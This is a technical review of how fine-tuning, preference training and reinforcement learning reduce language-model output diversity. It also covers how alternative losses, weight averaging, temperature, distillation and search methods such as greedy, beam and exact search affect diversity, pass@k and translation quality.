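A sharper model repeats itself more often, but the fall in its entropy does not measure how many different answers it has stopped giving. Entropy depends on how evenly a model spreads its probability over exact texts, and many texts can express the same answer. A model that gives one answer in 36 equally likely wordings has an entropy of 3.58 nats, while a model that gives four answers with one wording each has an entropy of at most 1.39 nats.

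Entropy can also fall while every answer remains likely to appear among a modest number of samples. Squaring the probabilities in the running example lowers entropy by 17%, from 1.03 to 0.85 nats, but 16 samples still contain an average of 2.82 of the three translations, compared with 2.97 before. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power (s = 4) reduces the average to 2.15. Mode collapse, the loss of valid alternatives, therefore depends on the number of samples as well as the distribution.

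### Measures of variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses several diversity measures, each computed on a set of outputs for the same prompt.

Lexical diversity concerns wording. It counts the distinct sequences of n tokens in the whole set and divides by the number one would expect from random draws:

U / [V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^T)]

Here T is the total number of sequences, U is the number of distinct ones and V is the vocabulary size. When T is much smaller than V, the result is close to U/T. The final figure is the average of the results for n from 1 to 5.

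Semantic diversity measures how much outputs differ in meaning. A separate model turns each output into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. It is 0 if all the vectors are the same and about 1 if the outputs are unrelated.

The effective number of modes, or Vendi score, uses the same similarities. For K outputs, one arranges them in a K × K matrix, divides by K and finds the eigenvalues λᵢ, which add up to 1. The score is

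exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If 16 outputs consist of four unrelated answers, each repeated four times, the score is 4 and semantic diversity is 0.80. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.9 count as 1.22 modes. Both measures use the same vectors, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

Lexical and semantic diversity can move in opposite directions. For example, a model might name one of four animals in a fixed sentence before training, and always name a cat afterwards, but in 16 different sentences. Its lexical diversity would rise and its semantic diversity would fall. Karouzos and colleagues found this pattern in stories, where lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in a base model to 0.80 in its fully trained version, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of modes fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The lexical measure also counts repetition within each story, so part of its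 rise may only mean that the trained model repeats itself less within a story.

### Three ways to train one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints from Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. Each has 7 billion parameters, and all descend from one base model. Three belong to the Think lineage, which used supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked answers with reasoning, written by two teacher models. Next came preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better answer in a pair, and then reinforcement learning with no KL penalty.

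Three more checkpoints belong to the Instruct lineage, which went through the same stages with different data. Its fine-tuning set had about 2.2 million examples from more sources and left out the reasoning. The last six checkpoints, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different rewards.

Each model generated 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6 on 15 tasks, ranging from summaries and programs to fiction and questions about contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts. The researchers removed any reasoning before measuring the answers. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

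| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The effective number of modes fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 at the end of both supervised lineages. Fine-tuning in the Think lineage removed 80% of semantic diversity on one set of news summaries but only 45% on IFEval, a set of instructions whose requirements a program can check.

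The RL-Zero result is less impressive because training had barely changed some of these models' abilities. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the base model answered 56% correctly at the first attempt and the six RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, while the final Think model reached 93%. In fiction, RL-Zero's stories were about as diverse as the base model's, but a judging model chose them over the base model's only about half the time. It chose the final Think and Instruct models' stories in 97% of comparisons. Models that learn more from reinforcement learning can lose much more diversity, as the runs with collapsing entropy showed. Even among the models in this comparison, the Instruct lineage lost 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K during its reinforcement learning stage.

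Measuring diversity with vectors may also miss some disagreement. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to estimate whether pairs of outputs imply or contradict each other. A score above 1 means that contradiction outweighs agreement. On PRISM, a set of value-laden questions, the final Think model had lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity, but the contradiction score had fallen only from 1.09 to 1.04. The answers had become alike in topic and phrasing but still made incompatible claims. It is unclear whether they represented different points of view or a single muddled one.

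The researchers also made the Think models answer without reasoning, to test whether the reasoning format itself limited diversity. Their conclusion that diversity did not recover holds for GSM8K, where semantic diversity went from 0.051 to 0.052 while accuracy fell by 18 points, but not for the three summary tasks. On one of these, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose substantially on the other two. The summaries also got worse, so some of the added diversity probably came from bad summaries.

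### Fewer mistakes or fewer solutions

When a model makes fewer mistakes, its outputs lose the unwanted variety that came from wrong answers. To separate this loss from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once across all 16 outputs and once across only the correct ones. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column gives the drop in diversity among correct outputs divided by the drop among all outputs.

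| Task | All outputs | Correct outputs | Share that remains among correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

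On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was in programs that did not work. On IFEval, the model lost almost as much variety among correct outputs as among all outputs. Karouzos and colleagues state lower shares in their text for some tasks: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. The MBPP figure is hard to reconcile with their measurements, which give over 60% for both lineages.

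These shares may understate the narrowing on hard tasks. A question counts only if a model answered it correctly at least twice, and a weak base model does that mostly on easy questions. Correct solutions to easy questions probably differ less, so the base model's solutions look less varied than they would on the full set.

Variety among answers affects how much a model gains from majority voting. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the final Think model's by 0.4. Most of that difference is inevitable, since the Think model was already right 93% of the time and had little left to gain. Two models with about 49% accuracy in algebra provide a fairer comparison. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model without reasoning, which had half as much variety among its correct answers, gained 7.

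### Narrow data or a sharpening loss

The largest loss of diversity in the study came from supervised fine-tuning with the ordinary log-likelihood loss, so collapse does not require a sharpening objective. A model that fully minimizes this loss has the same distribution as its training data. If two similar teachers wrote all the answers, the data are narrow, and a model that matches them perfectly will give much less varied answers than the base model.

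The Instruct lineage supports this explanation. Its fine-tuning started from the Think model that had lost 62% of the base model's diversity, and log-likelihood training on broader data reduced that loss to 38%.

The two fine-tuning stages started from different models and used data that differed in the number of sources, the mix of tasks and the presence of reasoning, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the number of teachers. The figures also don't show how much diversity each stage would remove in a different order. Preference training removed 23% in one lineage and 4% in the Think lineage, perhaps because the Think model had little diversity left by then. The study compares every model with the base model and not with the teachers' own answers, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned models' answers were as varied as their training data or less varied.

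The study did not vary the loss while keeping the data fixed at any stage, so it is not evidence that the objective is unimportant. Other experiments did vary the loss. In Lin and Ie's test on financial questions, a mildly sharpening loss raised both pass@1 and pass@16, although pass@16 does not measure variety among correct answers.

Most work on fixed data tests losses that flatten the distribution. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) compares several such losses on nine models. It reports that ordinary fine-tuning narrows what models generate and that a different loss on the same examples preserves more variety, so diversity depends on both the data and the objective. To measure the effect of sharpening directly, one would fine-tune the same base model on the same data with several values of a, then compare the variety among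 correct answers.

### Higher accuracy, fewer questions solved

Like reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning can raise accuracy on a single attempt but lower the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on 12,000 competition mathematics problems with the log-likelihood loss. The model had to answer without reasoning first.

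| Passes through the data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

As in reinforcement learning, this can happen only if P, the probability of a correct answer, falls on some questions while it rises on others. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, express this as a trade-off between the average error, 1 − P, and how much P varies between questions. For two attempts the relation is exact:

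average pass@2 = 1 − (average error)² − variance of P

If P is 0.5 on both questions, the average is 75%. If it is 1 on one and 0 on the other, pass@1 is still 50%, but the variance is 0.25 and pass@2 falls to 50%. For more attempts, Dang and colleagues prove only an upper limit:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(average error)² + variance of P]^(k/2)

The limit is loose when k is large. For the model that solves one question and never the other, it allows 99.6% at 16 attempts, while the true figure is 50%. At large k, the true figure depends on the share of questions for which P is close to zero.

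In experiments with two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, fine-tuning for ten passes through 30,000 mathematics examples pushed P towards 0 or 1. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early. In 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem, Gemma produced fewer different final answers and fewer different sequences of calculations as training went on. Much of its probability ended up on a single line of reasoning. If that reasoning is wrong, more attempts mostly repeat the mistake.

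Chen and colleagues likewise trace the effect to overconfidence. Late in the first pass, further training on the easiest problems already lowered pass@256 on the test problems, while training on harder problems still raised it. But part of the fall in their table may be because the model guesses less. Many competition problems have short numerical answers, and a model that spreads its probability over plausible numbers will often guess the right one in 4,000 attempts. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on full solutions instead, pass@64 fell only from 61.7% after three passes to 60.9% after five. Dang and colleagues also found a milder effect when they trained a larger model on 114,000 varied reasoning examples. Its pass@k began to improve more slowly but did not fall.

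### Losses that limit confidence

If many attempts are available, a developer can train for success over N attempts directly. The loss that Chen and colleagues propose, Direct Coverage Optimization (DCO), is

−log[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

where p is the probability of the training answer. Its gradient is that of the log-likelihood loss multiplied by

N p (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ / [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

With N = 256, this weight is 0.88 at p = 0.001, 0.21 at p = 0.01 and almost zero at p = 0.1. The model stops learning an answer once that answer is likely to appear in N attempts. Because the weight falls as p rises, the rule for score functions implies that the ideal solution is flatter than the data. In the running example with N = 16, the ideal probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31 instead of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

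Training for many attempts lowered accuracy on a single attempt. After five passes through the full solutions, training for N = 64 gave 64.3% accuracy at 64 attempts, compared with 60.9% for the log-likelihood loss, but 7.8% at one attempt, compared with 9.9%. No single N was best for every number of attempts.

A version of the method for formal proofs applies the loss to each proof step. With about 4,000 attempts per theorem, it raised the share of MiniF2F test theorems proved from 37.4% to at most 39.5%. Five models trained with different values of N together proved 43.6%, while the log-likelihood model proved 39.5% with the same total number of attempts. The five models together searched in more varied ways than any single setting did.

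Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, start from a different complaint. When the training text has "coffee", the log-likelihood loss lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to its probability, including a sensible alternative such as "tea". Their method, Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM), lowers mainly the tokens that the model rates most likely, and eases off once the training token leads. The loss on a token x is

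−log p(x) + Σ q(y) log p(y)

where q is the model's own distribution raised to the power 1/β and renormalised, with β between 0 and 1. Training treats q as a constant.

Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM's gradient is β times the gradient of a log-likelihood loss applied to q. The gradient with respect to a logit is q minus the data's probability, so it is zero when q equals the data distribution d, and so p is proportional to d^β. GEM therefore has the opposite effect to a sharpening loss, with s = β. For β = 0.7, the ideal probabilities in the running example are 0.45, 0.31 and 0.24.

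An ideal model trained with the log-likelihood loss and sampled at temperature 1/β would give the same probabilities as an ideal model trained with GEM. Any advantage of GEM over a higher temperature must therefore come from how training proceeds. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that fine-tuning usually stops well short of the ideal solution. Suppose the training token has a probability of 0.8 and one other token has 0.2. With β = 0.5, q gives the training token 0.94, so GEM pushes it up only 30% as hard as the log-likelihood loss does and changes the model less.

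Li and colleagues fine-tuned models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and report that GEM performed as well as log-likelihood training on ordinary tests. With repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B scored 5 points higher in chat and 8 points higher in programming when trained with GEM than with log-likelihood. GEM often needed only half as many samples for the same result, and it reduced the loss of earlier abilities by 83%. It needs about as much computation as ordinary training. GEM has a less visible drawback in calibration, because a model that reached its ideal solution would be underconfident about its most likely answer.

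Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, Tempered Focal (TOFU), multiplies the gradient of GEM by the weight that the focal loss gives each token. GEM is meant to preserve what the model knew before fine-tuning, while the focal weight is meant to make the model learn rare patterns in the new data. Klypa and Cherednichenko report that TOFU produces more diverse outputs with high quality across several models and tests.

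### Entropy bonuses, averaged weights and broader data

A more direct way to keep a model's outputs varied is to reward entropy during training, as the confidence penalty does. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, trained four 410-million-parameter models from scratch with different strengths of this reward, so the evidence concerns initial training rather than fine-tuning. Distinct-4 is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct. Self-BLEU measures how much outputs overlap, so a lower self-BLEU means more variety.

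| Strength of entropy reward | Distinct-4 | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.282 | 0.232 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 0.406 | 0.225 | 54 |
| 1 | 0.696 | 0.220 | 239 |
| 5 | 0.803 | 0.267 | 787 |

The weakest reward looks better than the strongest, which Mahapatra recommends. The weakest reward raised distinct-4 by 44% and perplexity by only 11%, and it brought the average frequency of 24 stylistic features, such as semicolons and bullet points, closest to that of human writing. The strongest setting had the worst overlap between outputs and a perplexity of 787. Mahapatra's view that this perplexity is a sign of diversity rather than poor quality is hard to accept, because a perplexity of 787 means that the model gives the tokens of real text a geometric mean probability of about one in 787, and random words would also score well on distinct-4.

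Dang and colleagues keep the loss unchanged and average the weights of two checkpoints, one from early in fine-tuning and one from the end. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. When a reward model or a majority vote chose among the answers, the averaged model scored 5% to 7% better on MATH500. It also learned faster in later reinforcement learning. Averaging adds no computation at inference. Most of these experiments used models of 2 billion parameters or fewer.

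In the Instruct lineage, fine-tuning on broader data restored a good part of the lost diversity, but preference training then removed most of that gain. After fine-tuning, the Instruct model scored 73% on GSM8K, compared with 92% for the Think model. The broader data probably didn't cause the lower score, because the Think model scored only 77% when it had to answer without reasoning.

### Raising the sampling temperature

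Raising the temperature can exactly undo token-level sharpening only if the sharpening was uniform, and real training is more selective. Suppose a base model gives two good tokens a probability of 0.45 each and ten bad ones 0.01 each. Fine-tuning on examples that contain only one of the good tokens might raise that token to 0.98, leaving 0.01 for the other good token and 0.001 for each bad one. At temperature 2, the other good token gets 0.07, but the bad tokens together get 0.22, because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely whether they are good or bad.

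Experiments support this. Dang and colleagues sampled fine-tuned Gemma models at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6. Higher temperatures improved pass@k but never raised it to the level of the final averaged model, and average accuracy fell at 1.5. A method that also excludes very unlikely tokens had the same trade-off. Yue and colleagues found a similar result in their temperature test on models trained by reinforcement learning.

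Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time alone cannot fix collapse, and cite Verine and others (2025) for the claim that temperature does not recover what training removed. Their temperature test covered only the base model, whose semantic diversity was 11% lower at a temperature of 0.6 than at its recommended settings. That drop is too small for temperature to be the cause of a 62% loss, but the test doesn't show how much a higher temperature would help the trained models.

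The trained model still contains some of the missing variety, but ordinary sampling often misses it. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.7 and the right one 0.2, two samples include the right answer only 36% of the time, while trying the two most likely distinct answers always includes it. For Gemma on GSM8K, the best pass@2 with ordinary sampling methods was 57%, but Dang and colleagues estimated that the correct answer was among the model's two most probable final answers for 76% of the problems. With four attempts, the figures were 67% and 83%. Finding the most probable answers takes many samples, because a model can reach the same answer through many lines of reasoning. The approach also works only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same.

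## Greedy search, beam search and the gap between them

When an application needs only one output, the developer usually wants the model's most probable one, and greedy search is the method that takes the least compute to look for it. Greedy search can miss that output if its first token is less probable than another token. In the earlier example, greedy search chose "He", which begins two translations with probability 0.3 each, and missed the translation beginning with "Yesterday", which has probability 0.4. Beam search with a beam of two found it. The greedy-beam gap is the difference in quality between the two searches' outputs. A sharper model should have a smaller gap, but the gap can shrink for good or bad reasons.

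### What sharpening does to each search

Raising next-token probabilities to a positive power never changes their order. Greedy search uses only the order, so it returns the same text. An ideal model trained with a sharpening loss on single tokens therefore has the same greedy output as an ideal model trained with the log-likelihood loss. If greedy output improves in practice, the cause must be something the ideal solution leaves out, such as limited capacity, noisy data or the path training takes.

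The fine-tuning results of Li and colleagues fit this pattern. The linear loss had a large advantage in mathematics, where they sampled at temperature 1, but no clear advantage in medicine, where they used temperature 0.

Token-level sharpening can change what beam search returns, because beam search compares partial outputs whose probabilities have been renormalised differently. With s = 2, the probability of the "Yesterday" translation falls from 0.40 to 0.31, and that of each "He" translation rises from 0.30 to 0.35. Greedy and beam search now both return a "He" translation, so the gap between them has closed, but only because beam search no longer returns the most common translation. A smaller gap is an improvement only if the greedy score rises.

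Sharpening whole outputs can change the greedy choice. With s = 2, the three translations have probabilities of 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26, so "He" is still slightly more likely than "Yesterday" as the first token. "Yesterday" becomes more likely when s passes 2.4, which corresponds to a loss exponent of about 0.58.

The loss that Shao and colleagues used for ordinary translation models is much milder. For a 25-token sentence it has s = 1.04, which would lower the probability of "He" only from 0.600 to 0.597. The effect is larger when one token can be continued in many more ways than another. If their continuations differ by 5 nats of Rényi entropy, the odds between the two tokens change by a factor of 1.23, which is enough to reverse a close decision but unlikely to change greedy output very much.

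### A sharpening loss in translation and summarisation

Shao and colleagues tested this loss on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs. They trained a Transformer for 200,000 steps with the log-likelihood loss, then 50,000 with the sharpening loss.

| Direction and training (BLEU) | Greedy | Beam of five | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, log-likelihood | 26.48 | 27.57 | 1.09 |
| English to German, sharpening | 26.92 | 27.78 | 0.86 |
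| German to English, log-likelihood | 29.78 | 31.21 | 1.43 |
| German to English, sharpening | 30.32 | 31.33 | 1.01 |

Both searches improved, but greedy search improved more, which narrowed the gap by 21% in one direction and 29% in the other. Most of the gap is still there. Greedy search on the new models scores lower than beam search on the old ones, so beam search remains the better choice for developers who have enough compute to run it.

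The loss also improved summarisation scores with a beam of four. ROUGE-2, which measures how many word pairs a summary shares with a human one, rose from 15.98 to 16.84 on CNN/DailyMail news articles and from 10.68 to 11.13 on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned two LLaMA models on 52,000 instructions with example answers and tested them on translation with a beam size of four. They repeated the experiment in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* using the Brier score on each token, a strictly proper loss that doesn't sharpen the ideal solution.

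| Model and loss (BLEU) | English to German | German to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, log-likelihood | 25.42 | 17.93 | 13.86 | 13.17 | 17.59 |
| 7B, sharpening | 27.57 | 19.88 | 15.00 | 15.28 | 19.43 |
| 7B, Brier | 29.15 | 21.09 | 15.74 | 17.75 | 20.93 |
| 13B, log-likelihood | 29.35 | 21.74 | 15.58 | 16.27 | 20.74 |
| 13B, sharpening | 28.75 | 22.20 | 16.25 | 20.08 | 21.82 |
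| 13B, Brier | 29.54 | 22.80 | 17.10 | 19.99 | 22.36 |

The sharpening loss made the 13-billion-parameter model worse at translating from English to German. Most of that model's average gain came from Chinese to English, and the other three directions improved by only 0.2 points on average. The Brier score did better than the sharpening loss in seven of the eight comparisons. In summarisation, the sharpening loss did slightly better, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, from 28.66 to 32.76, compared with 32.15 for the Brier score.

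The pattern was similar when Shao and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary English–German Transformer. The baseline scored 27.61, compared with 27.80 for the sharpening loss, 28.01 for the Brier score and 28.07 for the spherical score. They kept the total number of training steps fixed when they switched to the Brier and spherical scores, so those gains did not come from extra training.

A loss can therefore produce these improvements without having a sharper ideal solution. The sharpening loss and the Brier score both raise the probability of unlikely text only weakly. During fine-tuning with the Brier or spherical score, BLEU rose while the log-likelihood of the test translations got substantially worse, as one would expect if the model no longer covered unusual wordings. These comparisons used only beam search, so they do not show whether the Brier and spherical scores also narrow the gap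 between greedy and beam search.

### Training on a teacher's beam outputs

Developers can nearly close the gap between greedy and beam search without changing the loss. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) used a large teacher model with beam search to translate every sentence in the training set. They then trained a smaller student model on its translations instead of the human ones, with the ordinary log-likelihood loss.

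They compared this with word-level distillation, which trains the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the human translations. They also fine-tuned the teacher on its own outputs, using a beam of 35 for each sentence and keeping the output closest to the human translation.

| English–German model | Greedy (BLEU) | Beam of five (BLEU) | Gap | Average probability of greedy output | Perplexity on human translations |
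|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, human translations | 14.7 | 17.6 | 2.9 | 0.9% | 8.2 |
| Student, word-level distillation | 15.4 | 17.7 | 2.3 | 1.0% | 8.0 |
| Student, teacher's beam outputs | 18.9 | 19.0 | 0.1 | 16.9% | 22.7 |
| Teacher, human translations | 17.7 | 19.5 | 1.8 | 1.3% | 6.7 |
| Teacher, fine-tuned on own outputs | 19.6 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 8.2% | 10.4 |

The student trained on beam outputs gained 4.2 points with greedy search. After fine-tuning, the teacher did as well with greedy search as it had with beam search before. Because greedy search takes much less computation, the student translated about ten times as many words per second with it as the original teacher did with a beam of five.

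The two-translation example predicts the difference between word-level and sequence-level distillation. With greedy search, a student that perfectly matched the teacher's next-token probabilities would repeat the teacher's mistakes, but one that perfectly learned the teacher's beam outputs would produce those outputs, even when they start with a token that is less likely under the teacher. Human translators also make many arbitrary choices that a small model cannot predict, while a single teacher tends to translate similar sentences in similar ways.

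The method also makes the student fit human text less well. Its perplexity of 22.7 means that it assigns much lower probability to human translations than a student trained on them does. On a much smaller Thai–English dataset, the method reduced the gap between greedy and beam search from 2.1 to 0.6 points but did not eliminate it.

According to *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026), word-level and sequence-level distillation are still the two standard methods in translation. The paper also notes that the teacher's beam search can account for most of the computation in the sequence-level method, so part of the computation saved in decoding is moved to training.

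### Weighting tokens by their probability

*Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) introduces GOLD, a method that still trains on human text but weights each token differently. GOLD multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability by the token's current probability and by an estimate of the quality of that token and the next few.

The simplest version treats every human token as equally good, so the only weight is the token's probability. Like Dynamic Fine-Tuning, this version is the linear loss on single tokens, apart from practical details such as a minimum weight. Another version, GOLD-s, estimates quality using the probabilities from an ordinary likelihood-trained model, so unlikely tokens lose weight twice.

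The table compares GOLD-s with likelihood training on two tasks: writing a question about a passage (BLEU) and summarising CNN/DailyMail articles (ROUGE-2).

| Decoder | Questions, likelihood | Questions, GOLD-s | Summaries, likelihood | Summaries, GOLD-s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 14.13 | 16.06 | 17.40 | 18.51 |
| Beam of three | 14.19 | 15.84 | 17.65 | 18.44 |
| Beam of five | 14.07 | 15.74 | 17.63 | 18.25 |
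| Sampling from the top 5 tokens | 11.27 | 15.41 | 13.06 | 17.02 |
| Sampling from the top 20 tokens | 10.08 | 15.38 | 11.23 | 16.57 |

With GOLD-s, greedy search scored higher than beam search at both beam sizes. However, the likelihood-trained models scored almost the same with greedy and beam search on these tasks, so the table is more informative about sampling. Switching from greedy search to sampling from the top 20 tokens lowered the likelihood-trained question generation model's score by 4.1 points and the GOLD-s model's by only 0.7.

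Token-level sharpening cannot change an ideal model's greedy output, so something else must explain the higher greedy scores. Pang and He argue that likelihood training makes a model of limited capacity spread its probability over everything that people write, while GOLD lets it ignore the difficult cases. The distribution of losses supports this argument. The GOLD model gave more human tokens a loss close to zero, but also gave more a very large loss. Perplexity on the human questions rose from 29 to 158.

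The version equivalent to the linear loss raised the test score for questions from 14.23 to only 14.96, while GOLD-s raised it to 16.10. The linear-loss version also hardly changed the scores for summaries. Most of the benefit therefore came from the quality estimate. GOLD-s improved stronger models too, but by less, for example from 34.64 to 35.45 BLEU in German-to-English translation. When people compared 200 pairs of questions, they preferred the GOLD-s question in 38% of cases and the likelihood-trained model's in 28.5%, and the rest were ties.

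Pang and He accept that GOLD may not produce several good outputs for one prompt. They also warn that GOLD could put most of its probability on a single bland reply in open-ended dialogue, where that reply may be the most common.

### When the most probable output is a bad one

Better search helps only if more probable outputs are better. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes search errors, where the decoder misses the model's most probable output, from model errors, where the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. If the most probable output is bad, a decoder that makes fewer search errors will produce worse text.

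Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to count both kinds of error. Every additional token lowers an output's probability, so the search can abandon any partial output that is less probable than the best complete one found so far. The search is too slow for everyday use, but it finished for all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set.

| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable output | Returned an empty output |
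|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of ten | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model's most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. Beam search worked well because it failed to find these empty outputs. Even with a beam of 100, it missed the most probable output for 53.6% of sentences. With a larger Transformer, the most probable output was empty for 25.8% of sentences.

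An empty output can be the most likely one even when its probability is tiny. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.0001 to ending the output immediately, and 0.65 to each of the 25 tokens of a good translation. The whole translation has a probability of about 0.00002, so the empty output is about five times as likely. Non-empty outputs have a total probability of 0.9999, but it is spread over a vast number of sentences.

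The underlying fault is that the model gives too much probability to short outputs. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many came out only slightly longer than the minimum. They then fixed the exact length and compared scores on the roughly half of the test set where this slower search finished. Exact search scored 37.0 at the length beam search had chosen, the same as beam search, and 37.9 at the length of the human translation. The most probable output of the right length is therefore a good translation.

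A common remedy is to divide an output's log-probability by its length. This corrected the lengths, but exact search with the correction scored 36.4, below the 37.0 that beam search with a beam of ten scored without it.

### Wide beams and label smoothing

The bias toward short outputs explains why very wide beams reduce quality. In the survey's English–German experiment, BLEU was highest with a beam size of ten and fell with wider beams as the translations became too short.

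Label smoothing, which moves a small share of the probability in the training targets to the rest of the vocabulary, is partly responsible for beam search's bias toward short translations. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, show that with the usual share of 10%, an ideal model multiplies the probability of each plausible token by about 0.9. This lowers a translation's log-probability by 0.105 nats per token, which makes a 25-token translation 14 times less likely. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the probability of ending immediately is always at least 0.1/32,000. Any translation longer than 121 tokens is therefore less likely than an empty one, whatever the source sentence is.

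Liang and colleagues undo the smoothing by subtracting a constant from every next-token probability, setting negative results to zero and renormalising. This doesn't change which token is most likely, so greedy search returns the same text, but it changes how beam search ranks outputs of different lengths.

| Training and decoding (BLEU) | English–German, beam of 4 | English–German, beam of 200 | English–Chinese, beam of 4 | English–Chinese, beam of 200 |
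|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 40.3 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 24.8 |
| Smoothing | 40.0 | 37.2 | 29.5 | 23.7 |
| Smoothing with strong correction | 40.2 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 26.5 |

The models trained without smoothing also got worse with a beam of 200, by 2.1 and 3.8 points, so smoothing explains only part of the decline. The strong correction subtracts a thousand times more than the theory requires. In effect, it removes every token with a probability below about 0.3%, which helps for reasons beyond smoothing. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) names another cause, the use of a single end-of-sentence token for all sentences, which raises the probability of stopping immediately.

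Smoothing also makes the model underconfident about whole sentences. In English–German translation, the smoothed model's 200 best outputs had a combined probability of 3.1%, but they included the human translation 13.6% of the time. Without smoothing, the 200 best outputs had a combined probability of 9.7%. Mild sharpening would improve the smoothed model's calibration.

A different training objective can remove most of the empty outputs. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (Peters and Martins, 2021) replaces the softmax with entmax, a function that can give bad tokens a probability of exactly zero, and trains with a loss designed for it. In *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021), the English to German model gave the empty output a higher probability than the beam search result for 29.8% of sentences with softmax and 0.2% with one version of entmax.

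### Tasks with fewer valid outputs

If the empty output has the highest probability because the alternatives split the probability, the problem should be smaller in tasks with fewer valid outputs. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* by training the same kind of Transformer for translation and for grammar correction, without label smoothing. They measured a sentence's uncertainty by how many edits it takes to turn one human answer into another, relative to length. By this measure, translation is much more uncertain than grammar correction.

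Translation quality was highest with a beam of four and fell sharply with wider beams, while grammar correction quality levelled off at a beam of about ten. Beams wider than ten always found the most probable output in grammar correction, but in translation a beam of 500 still missed it for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair. The grammar model assigned its most probable output an average probability of 40%, whereas the 1,000 most probable translations of a sentence rarely had a combined probability of half.

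The pattern also appeared within each task. Among translations, a sentence's uncertainty had a correlation of −0.53 with the combined probability of its 100 best outputs and a weaker correlation of 0.24 with greedy search errors.

These results suggest that a concentrated distribution makes the most probable output easier to find and safer to use. However, the right output length is also easier to predict in grammar correction, because a corrected sentence is usually about as long as the original. The comparison therefore does not show that concentrating a translation model's probability by changing its loss would have the same benefit.

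### The data's mode and the model's mode

Whether sharpening avoids the bad-mode problem depends on which distribution it sharpens. Raising a trained model's whole-output probabilities to a power keeps their order, so if the empty output was the most probable, it remains so and gains probability. In the example with the 25-token translation, s = 2 raises the empty output's odds from about 5:1 to 23:1. A power sampler that sampled exactly from the sharpened distribution would therefore return more empty translations.

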